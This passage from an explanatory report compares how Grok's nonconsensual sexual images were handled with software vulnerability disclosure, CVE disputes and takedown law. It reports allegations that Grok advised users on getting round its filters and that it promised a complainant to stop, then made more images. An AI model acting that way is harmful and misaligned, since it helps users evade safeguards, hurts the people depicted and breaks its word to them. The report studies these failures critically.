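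The plaintiffs allege that this happened to Jane Doe 4. According to Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms representing her, xAI's only report about her contained the original, innocent photograph but no generated images or IP address. The firm also alleges that xAI did not answer investigators' repeated requests for the location information, which delayed the case for weeks. xAI did not respond to questions from NPR or CyberScoop, and NCMEC declined to comment, so outsiders cannot check these allegations.

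Oregon alleges that xAI has sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports since 2025 and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* (2026), xAI gave figures for 2026 in its suit against the user: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests. These figures do not answer Oregon's complaint, because they do not show how many reports contained enough information to find a suspect.

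Oregon also cites a rise in reports from xAI and X together, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase may reflect more abuse, better detection or both. The total includes reports from X, where people can upload material made without Grok, so it cannot show how many images Grok made.

### Why nobody can simply send the picture

The daughter in the invented report can attach the picture of her car, but someone reporting a sexual image of a child generally cannot attach the image, because US law makes it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute such material. This includes pictures altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct, even if no abuse took place.

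This also limits the developer, whose staff cannot pass copies around the company or send them to an outside detector firm. Federal law gives some protection to a provider that keeps material to report it, but the provider is expected to restrict access. The developer cannot test the claim by trying to reproduce the images either, since a successful attempt would create new illegal material.

A reporter can still give NCMEC or the police a link, an account name and a time. The developer can search its logs for those details, or for the wording of a request. It may also be able to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files. The Tennessee plaintiffs learned from police that a national database managed by NCMEC now holds digital identifiers for the images of them. If xAI kept Grok's outputs, it could compare their hashes with those in the database without anyone sending it a picture.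 A match would be strong evidence that Grok made the image, but the lack of one would mean little if the app had resized the files or xAI had deleted its copies.

Similarly, when AI Forensics found images of people it suspected were minors, it reported the images to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French body that handles reports of such material, and did not publish them.

### How xAI and X answered complaints

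When the Associated Press asked xAI about the images in early January, it got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". X did not deny that the images existed, according to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026). Its Safety account said X removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement.

Some people in the images describe a worse response. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) quotes Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint, which alleges that she reported the images of her on about 2 January and that X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them. If this is true, X gave her reason to think the images had been removed when they had not. X could have avoided this by telling her whether it had removed each post for everyone or only hidden it from her.

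St. Clair alleges that Grok promised to stop making sexual images of her and then made many more. Such a promise does little unless the filters also change, so a developer should send these complaints to a person who can block further requests for images of the complainant.

Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH found were still accessible on X at least a week later, according to the states. Silverman counts the week from when CCDH identified the images, while The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes them as having been "flagged". The figure shows that X was slow to act on complaints if someone had reported the images to it, but otherwise only that X had failed to find them itself. In either case, the images stayed online after X had promised to remove such content.

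### What changed, and what later checks found

X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). Payment records can help identify who made a request, but the change did not stop paying users from making the images. In AI Forensics' data, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The Tennessee plaintiffs object that, after the change, xAI was profiting from every such image.

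On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then, AI Forensics had seen the share of images with minimal attire fall from about half to below 10%. The New York Times (2026) reported that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's separate app or website. The Associated Press found that a free X account in California could still make such images after xAI said it had restricted the tool.

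The evidence from later months is mixed. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the subjects' consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared. But researchers told WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced the number of "undressing" images. In July, NPR asked the free version of Grok to "put her in a bikini" and got an image-loading error. A safeguard or an ordinary fault might have caused the error, and one request is not enough to tell which.

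Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. xAI described its later fixes to the commissioner, who concluded that the company had not shown that they worked. In November, xAI said that it checks every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards. Oregon and Virginia allege that Grok can still produce sexual images of people without their consent, and that it gives users advice on how to get round its filters.

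xAI could let an independent tester try a fixed set of requests on X, the app, the website and the API after each change, using adults who had consented to the use of their photos. Such a test could show whether the fixes work now, but only old records can show who made the images in the lawsuits. On 8 January the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok, but only until the end of 2026.

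## How software security handles disputed vulnerability reports

When Elon Musk denied knowing of any naked underage images made by Grok, people outside xAI had no agreed procedure for disputing his denial. Software security has had such procedures for decades, because researchers and software makers often disagree about whether a flaw is real or dangerous. These procedures work best when someone else can repeat the reporter's steps, which is rarely possible with a misuse report.

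### From report to repair

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher tells a software maker about a weakness privately, so that the maker can release a fix before attackers learn the details. Two international standards describe the maker's part: ISO/IEC 29147 covers its dealings with outsiders, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers its internal work. The CERT Coordination Center's guide to the subject adds the roles of everyone else involved. The process has five main steps, and the published policy of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, shows how one project carries them out:

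1. The maker receives the report. curl takes serious reports privately on the platform HackerOne and asks for less serious ones in its public issue tracker.
2. The maker acknowledges it. At curl, a member of the security team confirms that a human has seen the report.
3. The maker validates the claim, usually by reproducing the flaw. If curl's team rejects a report, it explains why.
4. The maker repairs the flaw and tests the repair.
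5. The maker publishes the fix with an advisory, a notice explaining who is affected. curl also publishes the reports it rejected, so outsiders can check its reasons.

An AI developer could copy most of this, but it could not publish every misuse report, because many contain private details about victims. It could still publish how many cases it had confirmed, excluded or left undetermined.

If the reporter and the software maker disagree, either can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. The coordinator can contact a maker that has stopped answering, examine the technical evidence and bring in other affected companies. By default, the center publishes a report 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, whether or not a fix exists, so a maker cannot prevent publication by ignoring the report. Misuse reports have no equivalent deadline, and publishing one could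 expose the victim.

### The CVE catalogue and its "disputed" tag

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations are allowed to add entries. Many of them make the software they add entries for, so they have an interest in deciding that it is sound.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let a software maker decide first whether to give a reported flaw a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and can then have another organisation create the CVE entry. A maker loses its right to decide first if it accepts requests only under terms that would restrict publication. If an organisation can't determine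 after a reasonable effort whether a vulnerability exists, it should create the entry so that people can identify and discuss the problem.

Anyone may contest a CVE entry or a refusal to create one. The responsible organisation can correct the entry, reject it or mark it "disputed". A disputed entry stays public with an explanation, and members of the CVE Program must show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the entry. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast with members of the programme's board.

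The CVE Program (2022) originally gave organisations three business days to acknowledge an objection to an entry and normally five more to decide, after which the objector could appeal. One ground for objecting was that the entry lacked the information needed to re-create the flaw. VulDB, a vulnerability database, lists a second version of this policy as in force since July 2025.

runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 126 entries marked as disputed and 17 rejected after a dispute, out of 31,103 entries for 2023. People may have disagreed with some of the others without disputing them, since runZero suggests that objecting may take too much effort.

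A coordinator can also help before an entry exists. According to CVE Board minutes, a researcher and a software maker disagreed about whether a flaw was a vulnerability. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs much of the catalogue, put the maker in touch with the organisation representing the researcher, and that organisation eventually published the entry. The Board also reports a separate discussion of permanently disputed entries, in which some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others thought users gained more from seeing both positions.

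People can dispute a claim that the evidence has settled, and a claim can be undetermined even when nobody disputes it, so an AI developer's case file should record both the finding and who disagrees with it. In the Mexican government breach, for example, a public database could mark the theft as disputed without casting doubt on the confirmed misuse of Claude.

### CVE-2020-19909, a disputed entry

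In August 2023 the catalogue gained an entry for a bug that curl had fixed in 2019. Users can tell curl how many seconds to wait before it retries a failed transfer. curl multiplied this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and if the result was too large to store, the wait came out far too short. On a system that stored the result as a 32-bit number, a user had to request a delay of about 25 days to trigger the bug.

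Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, asked MITRE to remove the entry because he did not consider the bug a security problem. MITRE refused the next day, in a reply that curl published on its mailing list (curl, 2023). *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (Stenberg, 2023) quotes MITRE as saying that there were "multiple perspectives" on whether the entry was helpful. MITRE argued that the overflow could cause a denial of service, because curl might retry much more often than documented and overload a server.

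Both sides agreed about what the code did but disagreed about whether it mattered, so reproducing the bug could not settle the dispute. MITRE later marked the entry as disputed and added a note that the harm was possible in theory but not especially plausible. A reader can now see that the bug existed and why many people think it harmless. But security staff who rely on automated scanners may see only a numbered vulnerability and spend time on it anyway.

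An organisation can also use the tag to avoid making a decision. In a later dispute over another curl entry, MITRE preferred marking the entry "disputed" to rejecting it, partly because it expected the reporter to appeal a rejection. Stenberg objected that MITRE had not explained why it thought the flaw deserved an entry.

curl has since gained the right to assign its own numbers, and its first formal dispute in that role came from the other side. A reporter wanted an entry for a bug that could make curl accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. Such addresses do not work in the internet's normal naming system, so curl's team considered the risk too small. As Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute*, the reporter appealed on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times, then sided with it on 24 June.

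The process took more than four months, but curl's maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025, before deciding whether to call it a vulnerability. Microsoft likewise tightened Designer's filters without establishing whether the Taylor Swift images came from Designer.

### When AI made reports cheap

Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May 2026 curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. The maintainers were so overloaded that they took no reports in July, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

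In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which has paid more than $100,000 in rewards for finding 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Somewhat more than 15% of reports were valid in earlier years, but below 5% were valid in 2025. Many of the new reports were AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist, and the team could spend a long time disproving each one.

curl first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming reduced the problem without ending it. curl closed the bounty at the end of January 2026.

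The reports then improved, while their number kept growing:

| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Somewhat above 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

Closing the bounty probably explains only part of this. Reports fell at first, but curl had also moved its reporting to GitHub, and the high volume resumed after it returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. More than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better AI models are a more likely reason for the higher quality. In autumn 2026 he reported that invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

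A true vulnerability report can take more work than a false one. Maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it, but a true one also needs a patch and an advisory. In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one to be completely wrong. The change recommended in that last report would have created the weakness it warned about.

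The scanner therefore found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases, but was usually wrong about how serious it was. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model labelled five findings "confirmed", and the curl team accepted one of them. A developer reading a polished misuse report should likewise judge each claim separately.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled minor reports in public so that more people can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, a risk the project accepts only for less serious flaws. An AI developer could share far less of a misuse report, but it could ask outside experts to help with cases whose victims had consented.

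curl's July break from vulnerability reports went well. The project had received a warning that some critical reports required an answer within 72 hours, but nobody needed to make an emergency CVE assignment, as Stenberg reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and earlier posts. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. An AI developer should not take a similar break from misuse reports, because account logs may be gone by the time it ends, whereas a software flaw will usually still be there.

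### Charging, ranking and identifying reporters

A small fee would make mass reporting expensive, since 1,000 reports at £5 each would cost £5,000. Stenberg rejected the idea because a fee would create work handling international payments, refunds and complaints, and would deter some people with genuine findings. The case against a fee is stronger for misuse reports, because the reporter may be a victim who has already lost money. A deposit that the developer refunded only for confirmed reports would be little better, because honest people whose cases remained undetermined would lose their money.

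Ranking reporters by their record would help a developer reach the most reliable reports sooner. Stenberg expects curl to need more shared information about how reporters have behaved elsewhere, although HackerOne's existing reputation system had not kept out bad reports. But most victims report only once, so they have no record. A developer could move a researcher's report up the queue because of a good record, but it shouldn't doubt a victim for lacking one.

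curl requires reporters to have an account, and Stenberg would also like to limit how often each person can report and to restrict new accounts. Such limits deter casual abuse, but as LWN's account of the bans shows, a determined sender can start again under another name. Requiring official identity documents would be harder to evade, but it would frighten off whistleblowers and people who fear the person who harmed them. FLARE-AI left contact details optional for a similar reason.

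The better approach is to match the identity check to what the reporter asks for. The daughter in the invented report should not need a passport to have the developer preserve its logs, but she should have to prove who she is before it sends her any private information about the case. Even then, the developer may not be free to give her the user's name.

A less burdensome filter is to ask for a short summary in the reporter's own words. The curl project asks for this because AI-written explanations are often needlessly long. A victim could still use AI to translate or organise the full account, which a ban on AI would prevent.

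### Deciding which reports come first

A team still needs a way to rank the reports that pass its filters. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does this with a decision tree instead of a numerical score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In the institute's version for organisations that install fixes, a report's priority depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers can automate the attack and how badly it could harm people.

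CISA's version asks about the attack's technical impact instead of the system's exposure. Suppose that a hospital relies on curl to upload patient records and learns of CVE-2026-92392, a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the hospital's machine. From the details that Stenberg published in October 2026, the hospital could answer CISA's four questions like this:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
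|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | Public demonstration only | The published report includes a demonstration that others can run |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No | The victim must upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server |
| How much control would an attacker gain? | Total | The attacker could run code |
| How much would an attack affect essential services and public well-being? | High | The hospital needs the records to treat patients |

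These answers lead to "Attend", meaning the hospital should install the fix sooner than its normal schedule. If attackers began using the flaw, the result would rise to "Act", meaning the hospital should install the fix as soon as possible. Without the public demonstration, the result would be "Track*", meaning the hospital could follow its normal schedule but should watch for changes.

The tree can raise a case's priority before anyone knows who the attackers are, and this would also be useful for misuse reports. But it assumes that the vulnerability exists. A developer using a similar tree for misuse reports would also need to consider how soon the evidence might disappear and how likely the claim is to be true, because otherwise anyone could get top priority by alleging something terrible.

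### What a failed reproduction proves

AI tools now also supply many of the tests that security teams need. Writing a reproducer, a program that triggers the reported flaw, used to be hard work but now takes "a prompt or two", according to Stenberg. curl's team can run the reproducer on the same version of the software, so even an anonymous reporter can prove a claim.

A misuse report usually can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a fraud to see whether it happened. AI can write the daughter's letter or fake her father's bank statement. Cheap AI therefore mostly gives misuse teams more claims, whereas it gives security teams both more claims and more ways to check them.

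Some software flaws are also difficult to reproduce. An attack using CVE-2026-92392 depends on how the victim's computer arranges its memory, which differs between systems, and most attempts would probably just crash the program. Variation is normal in AI models, because many choose partly at random among possible outputs.

Suppose that a certain request produces a harmful result with probability q on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is

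(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the reported result, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The developer would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the result at least once. A persistent user needs only one success and can keep trying.

Even 300 failures are evidence only about the request and model version that the developer tested. If the fraudster used different words, q could be high for the fraudster's request even if it was zero for the developer's. Microsoft's failure to reproduce the Swift images had this weakness. A developer that reports a failed reproduction should therefore give the request, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts.

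Reproducing a picture usually shows only that the model could have made it. Reproduction can show more when the developer has kept the original request, the model version and the random seed (the number that starts the generator's random choices), but not the picture itself. Many image generators can then produce almost exactly the same picture again, and a close match with the father's copy would be strong evidence that the model made it.

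An AI developer should not adopt the CVE Program's 2022 rule that people may contest a record if it lacks the information needed to reproduce the flaw. The rule was sensible for software, but it would let a developer contest almost every report from a victim.

Bug-bounty programmes for AI also favour faults that someone can reproduce and fix. When OpenAI launched its programme in 2023, it excluded harmful model outputs unless they had a separate security impact, because it did not regard them as discrete bugs that it could fix directly. When Google launched its AI programme in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other content problems, and directed people to the feedback tools in its products instead. Anthropic has offered rewards for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, but a tester can rerun those. The daughter has no technique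 to submit, although she has evidence of harm.

Her report would probably not qualify for the CVE catalogue either. The CVE Program forbids organisations to refuse an entry solely because the technology is AI, but it still requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to breach security. An image generator that draws a wrecked car on request is working as intended. A developer that sends every report to its security team may therefore close serious cases because they fall outside that team's responsibilities, as Microsoft did with Shane Jones's warning. The developer needs a separate team whose job includes harm to people outside the company.

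## How platforms act on notices they cannot fully check

Social networks and other online platforms already have teams that deal with harm to outsiders, because people constantly ask them to remove posts. The staff often cannot tell whether a complaint is true. They may have only a nude picture and a message from someone who says she never agreed to its publication. In the United States and the European Union, the law sets out what a platform must do once it receives a notice, meaning a complaint that meets the legal requirements for imposing a duty on the company. The duty depends on whether the content is unlawful, not on which AI model produced it, so a platform can remove a picture without knowing its origin.

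### The US Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) in May 2025. One part makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. The other part requires platforms to remove such images when the person shown asks. The request must be in writing and contain:

- a physical or electronic signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them
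- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform judge this
- contact details.

After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The request does not have to include proof that the image is fake or name the tool that made it. The Act does not explain how a platform should check the signature or the claim about consent.

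The duty covers only "intimate" images, a term the Act takes from a 2022 law on nudity and sexual conduct. Many of Grok's pictures of people in bikinis would probably fall outside it. The picture of the wrecked car in the daughter's report would too, even if someone clearly used it for fraud.

A service must comply if it is open to the public and mainly provides a forum for user content, or if publishing, hosting or making available nonconsensual intimate images is a regular part of its business. E-mail and broadband providers are exempt, as are most sites whose operators choose the content themselves.

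An image generator could meet either test. One with a large public gallery might count as a forum, although its owner could argue that the gallery is a side feature. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* advises AI companies to look at what users can do with images in each product, since even a service built on a text model may let them store and share pictures. The second test fits "nudify" sites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. But a removal request can cover only an image "published on the covered platform". A generator that shows a picture to one user has arguably not published it, even if that user then posts it elsewhere.

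### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026. In the week before, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. The FTC's published list of recipients did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 20 May the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools. Its letter template (FTC, 2026) says that staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform and has no process for removal requests. The letter adds that this is not a formal determination, and a court might read the Act differently from the FTC's staff. The letter concerns images on the nudify sites themselves, so a victim whose picture has moved to a social network would have to send a request there.

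Companies that break the removal rule risk civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. On 23 September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints about slow platforms. The agency does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or penalty under the rule, so it is unclear how much care it will expect from a platform that doubts a request.

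The FTC's guidance for businesses goes further than the Act. It recommends that platforms accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a case number, and tell the person whether the image was removed and, if not, why. An AI developer could do the same for misuse reports. The victim, the platform, the developer and the police could use the case number to make sure they were discussing the same image.

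### The EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers every kind of illegal content, from fraudulent advertisements to threats, and leaves other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. Under Article 16, any company that hosts content for its users must let people submit notices electronically. The company must make it easy for them to provide:

- a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal
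- its exact location, such as a web address
- the sender's name and e-mail address, except in reports of certain child sexual abuse offences
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

Hosts are normally not liable for illegal content that they do not know about, but they can lose this protection if they learn of it and fail to act quickly. A notice gives a host that knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A threat to kill a named person would usually pass this test, but an accusation that a businessman lied about his former partner usually would not, because the host would have to investigate the facts first.

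The DSA requires hosts to decide on notices in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way, and to tell the sender the result. It sets no general deadline like the 48 hours in the American law.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that restricts a user's content must normally tell that user what it has done, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how to challenge the decision. It may reveal who sent the notice only where strictly necessary. A user who learns that an ex-partner complained might retaliate, so an AI developer should protect the identities of people who report misuse in the same way.

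Online platforms, the hosts that spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small businesses. For at least six months after a decision, users and people whose notices the platform rejected can complain through its own free system, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. They can also go to a certified independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

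Article 22 creates "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has recognised as expert, independent of the platforms and accurate. Platforms must give their notices priority but do not have to accept them. If a flagger sends many poor notices, the platform can report this to the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status. A victims' helpline could play a similar role for AI developers by checking who a victim is and vouching for her without giving the developer her name.

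Article 23 requires platforms to stop processing notices, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the person's total, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. An AI developer that copied this rule should not count undetermined reports against the reporter. Someone who reports five pictures that the developer cannot trace may be the victim of five fakes made with an open-weight model.

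### Which AI services the European rules reach

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The duties include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data.

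The designation alone does not make ChatGPT subject to the notice rules, because Articles 16 and 17 apply to hosts and Articles 20 to 23 to online platforms. Under the DSA, a chatbot is also a host if it stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. It is unsettled how far this covers a picture that the company's own model has generated. The question is even harder for Grok's public replies on X, which the chatbot's own account posted.

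The reach of the two laws therefore depends mainly on where the picture is:

| Where the picture is | Take It Down Act | DSA notice rules |
|---|---|---|
| Post on a social network | Applies if the image is intimate and nonconsensual | Apply if the content is illegal |
| Public gallery of an image generator | Applies if the service is mainly a forum, which may be disputed | Probably apply if users choose to publish there |
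| Nudify site that displays the results | Applies, in the view of FTC staff | Probably apply if it stores pictures for users |
| Generator's private storage for one user | Probably does not apply, because nobody has published the image there | May apply, but an outsider cannot give the location |
| Only on the user's own device | Gives the developer nothing to remove | Give the developer nothing to remove |

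In the fourth situation, a victim may know that a picture exists but be unable to see the account that holds it. She cannot provide a web address, so her message may never count as a notice. The developer can still search for a matching output.

### What a developer that hosts nothing can do

A developer that neither publishes nor stores its model's outputs has no picture to take down under a removal law, and no deadline to meet. It can still help the victim without first finding out whether its model was involved.

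The developer should first send the victim directly to the platform's form, where she can request removal. The 48 hours begin only when she writes to the platform, and a victim who writes to the developer first may lose a day before anyone tells her this. The developer can also point her to StopNCII.org, a free service for adults. The FTC explains that the service creates a digital fingerprint of the picture and shares only the fingerprint with participating platforms, which look for matches. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of children.

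A developer could refuse to edit any uploaded picture that matches one of these fingerprints. This would help when someone tries to alter an intimate image already in circulation. It would do little against nudify requests, because they usually start from an innocent photograph that has no fingerprint on the list.

The developer can also block requests that name the victim, preserve its logs and ask the platform to keep a record of who posted the picture and when. This last step is urgent because a fast removal can make attribution harder, and the developer may have only a screenshot to compare with its outputs. The platform can remove a post from public view without deleting the upload records.

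### How often notices are wrong

The largest body of evidence comes from copyright, where US law has long encouraged platforms to remove material when they receive a notice. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked by hand a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from Lumen, a public archive of such notices. The sample came from more than 108 million requests made over six months in 2013, nearly all of them to Google's web search.

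In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. Across the whole archive, that would be about 4.5 million requests. In 28.4%, the request's validity was clearly in question, for example because a legal element was missing or because copyright law might permit the use. The researchers could not prove that these requests were invalid, because they could judge only from the notice and whatever material they could still find.

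Most of those requests came from companies using automated systems. The researchers also studied requests to Google's image search, where more of the senders were individuals, and found that about 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent about half of those requests, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for individuals in general. The case shows how much one persistent sender can distort a reporting system, the problem Article 23 addresses.

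A developer cannot use either figure to estimate what share of misuse reports is false. A film studio's software can send a million notices that nobody has looked at, while a woman who reports a fake nude of herself usually knows that she never posed for it. She is less likely to be right about which model made the image, but a platform does not need to know that to act on her report.

An older experiment tested how internet providers respond to false complaints. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, placed an out-of-copyright text from 1871 on websites hosted by ten providers. She complained to them from a free e-mail account in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven providers removed the text, and one sent her the customer's personal details. Ten providers are too few for a reliable removal rate, and practice may have changed since. But the test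 avoids the main weakness of the larger study, because Nas knew that every complaint was false.

AI has made such complaints easier to write. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a small number of accounts, working mainly in Vietnamese, that used the company's models to write complaints about posts by independent Vietnamese media on Facebook and YouTube. The users gave the models only titles and descriptions, so the complaints were mostly generic claims that a video broke the rules, with no evidence.

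OpenAI banned the accounts but could not tell whether anyone had filed the complaints. The posts it identified were still online, perhaps because the platforms had rejected the complaints or because nobody had sent them. Facebook and YouTube could have checked their own records for the complaints but could not easily have known that an AI model wrote them. The case is good evidence that someone prepared to abuse the reporting system, but it does not show that the abuse succeeded.

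Requiring evidence for each notice would have stopped complaints this vague. It would do less to stop false notices written with current models, which can watch a video and write a detailed, plausible but false account of it. Platforms would do better to check facts that a stranger cannot fake, such as whether the complainant is the person in the picture.

### Removing first and checking later

The argument for removing an intimate image before checking the complaint is that wrongly leaving it up is harder to undo than wrongly removing it. If the platform leaves up a real victim's picture while it investigates, others can copy it, and taking down the original later won't remove the copies. The platform can usually restore a lawful picture that it hid by mistake. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) calls the effects on victims' private lives catastrophic,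 whether the images are real or fake. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has interviewed victims of nudified images. She told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that some missed school and feared the pictures would follow them into college and work.

Let v be the probability that the complaint is justified, H the harm of leaving an unlawful picture up during the check, and S the harm of hiding a lawful one for the same time. Removing first does less expected harm when vH is greater than (1 − v)S, or

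v > S / (H + S).

If wrongly leaving a picture up does nine times as much harm as wrongly removing it, the platform should remove it whenever the complaint has more than a 10% chance of being justified. If the two harms are equal, the chance should be more than 50%. For a fake nude of a private person, the lower threshold seems about right. For a video of a politician taking a bribe, wrongly removing it may do far more harm than wrongly leaving it up, especially in the last days before an election, when restoring it a week later would be useless.

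The platform's own interests may lead it to set a much lower threshold for removal. Under the Take It Down Act, a company that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of up to $53,088. A company that removes a picture in good faith, because the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, is not liable for the removal even if the picture turns out to be lawful. At the maximum penalty, ignoring a request with a 1% chance of being valid has an expected cost of about $530. A careful human review could easily cost less than that, but automatic removal costs even less.

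The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this will suppress lawful speech, and says the removal rule covers much more content than the crime does. The text of the Act supports this, since publishing a picture of an adult is a crime only if, among other things, the picture is not a matter of public concern, and the removal rule has no such condition. Pfefferkorn also expects people to misuse the process, and recalled Trump's remark that he planned to use the law against unfavourable material about himself.

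Courts may still narrow the Take It Down Act's removal rule. Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) concludes from rulings on state laws that the First Amendment likely bars laws that make platforms remove content because of its subject matter. In one of those cases, a trial court objected to a Virginia law because it exempted sites whose operators choose their own content. The Take It Down Act has a similar exemption, but the Act covers only a narrow kind of privacy violation, so a court could find that it meets even the strictest constitutional test.

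Letting people reverse mistakes can answer much of the objection to fast removal. The removal part of the Take It Down Act gives the uploader no right to an explanation, an appeal or restoration, and sets no penalty for false requests. US copyright law provides all of these except the explanation. An uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then generally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice can be liable for damages. The DSA requires platforms to give users an explanation, because without one they may not know that there is anything to appeal.

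These safeguards work only if people use them. YouTube's first copyright transparency report, for the first half of 2021, counted about 722 million claims by Content ID, its automatic matching system. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won about 60% of those disputes. Some uploaders who did not dispute claims must have accepted them as correct, but others probably did not know their rights or feared losing their accounts, so the number of successful disputes is a minimum for the number of mistakes. An anonymous critic of a government has even more reason not to dispute a claim, since doing so may require giving a name.

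Penalties also fail to deter some false notices. Copyright complainants can often claim an honest mistake, and Article 23 requires frequent abuse, so it does not deter someone who needs only one false notice at the right moment. A platform can reduce the damage by having a person quickly review removals that concern journalists, candidates or public events. Pfefferkorn wants platforms to publish how many Take It Down requests they receive, how many they refuse and why. Publishing how many removals they later reverse would also help show whether 48 hours is long enough for a proper check.

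An AI developer can use the same threshold for its own interim measures, since S is small when the developer blocks new pictures of a named private person and larger when it suspends an account that someone needs for work. The developer can reverse a suspension, but it cannot take back the fraudster's name after giving it to whoever wrote the daughter's report.

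## Rules that require a report before the cause is proved: medicines, devices and AI

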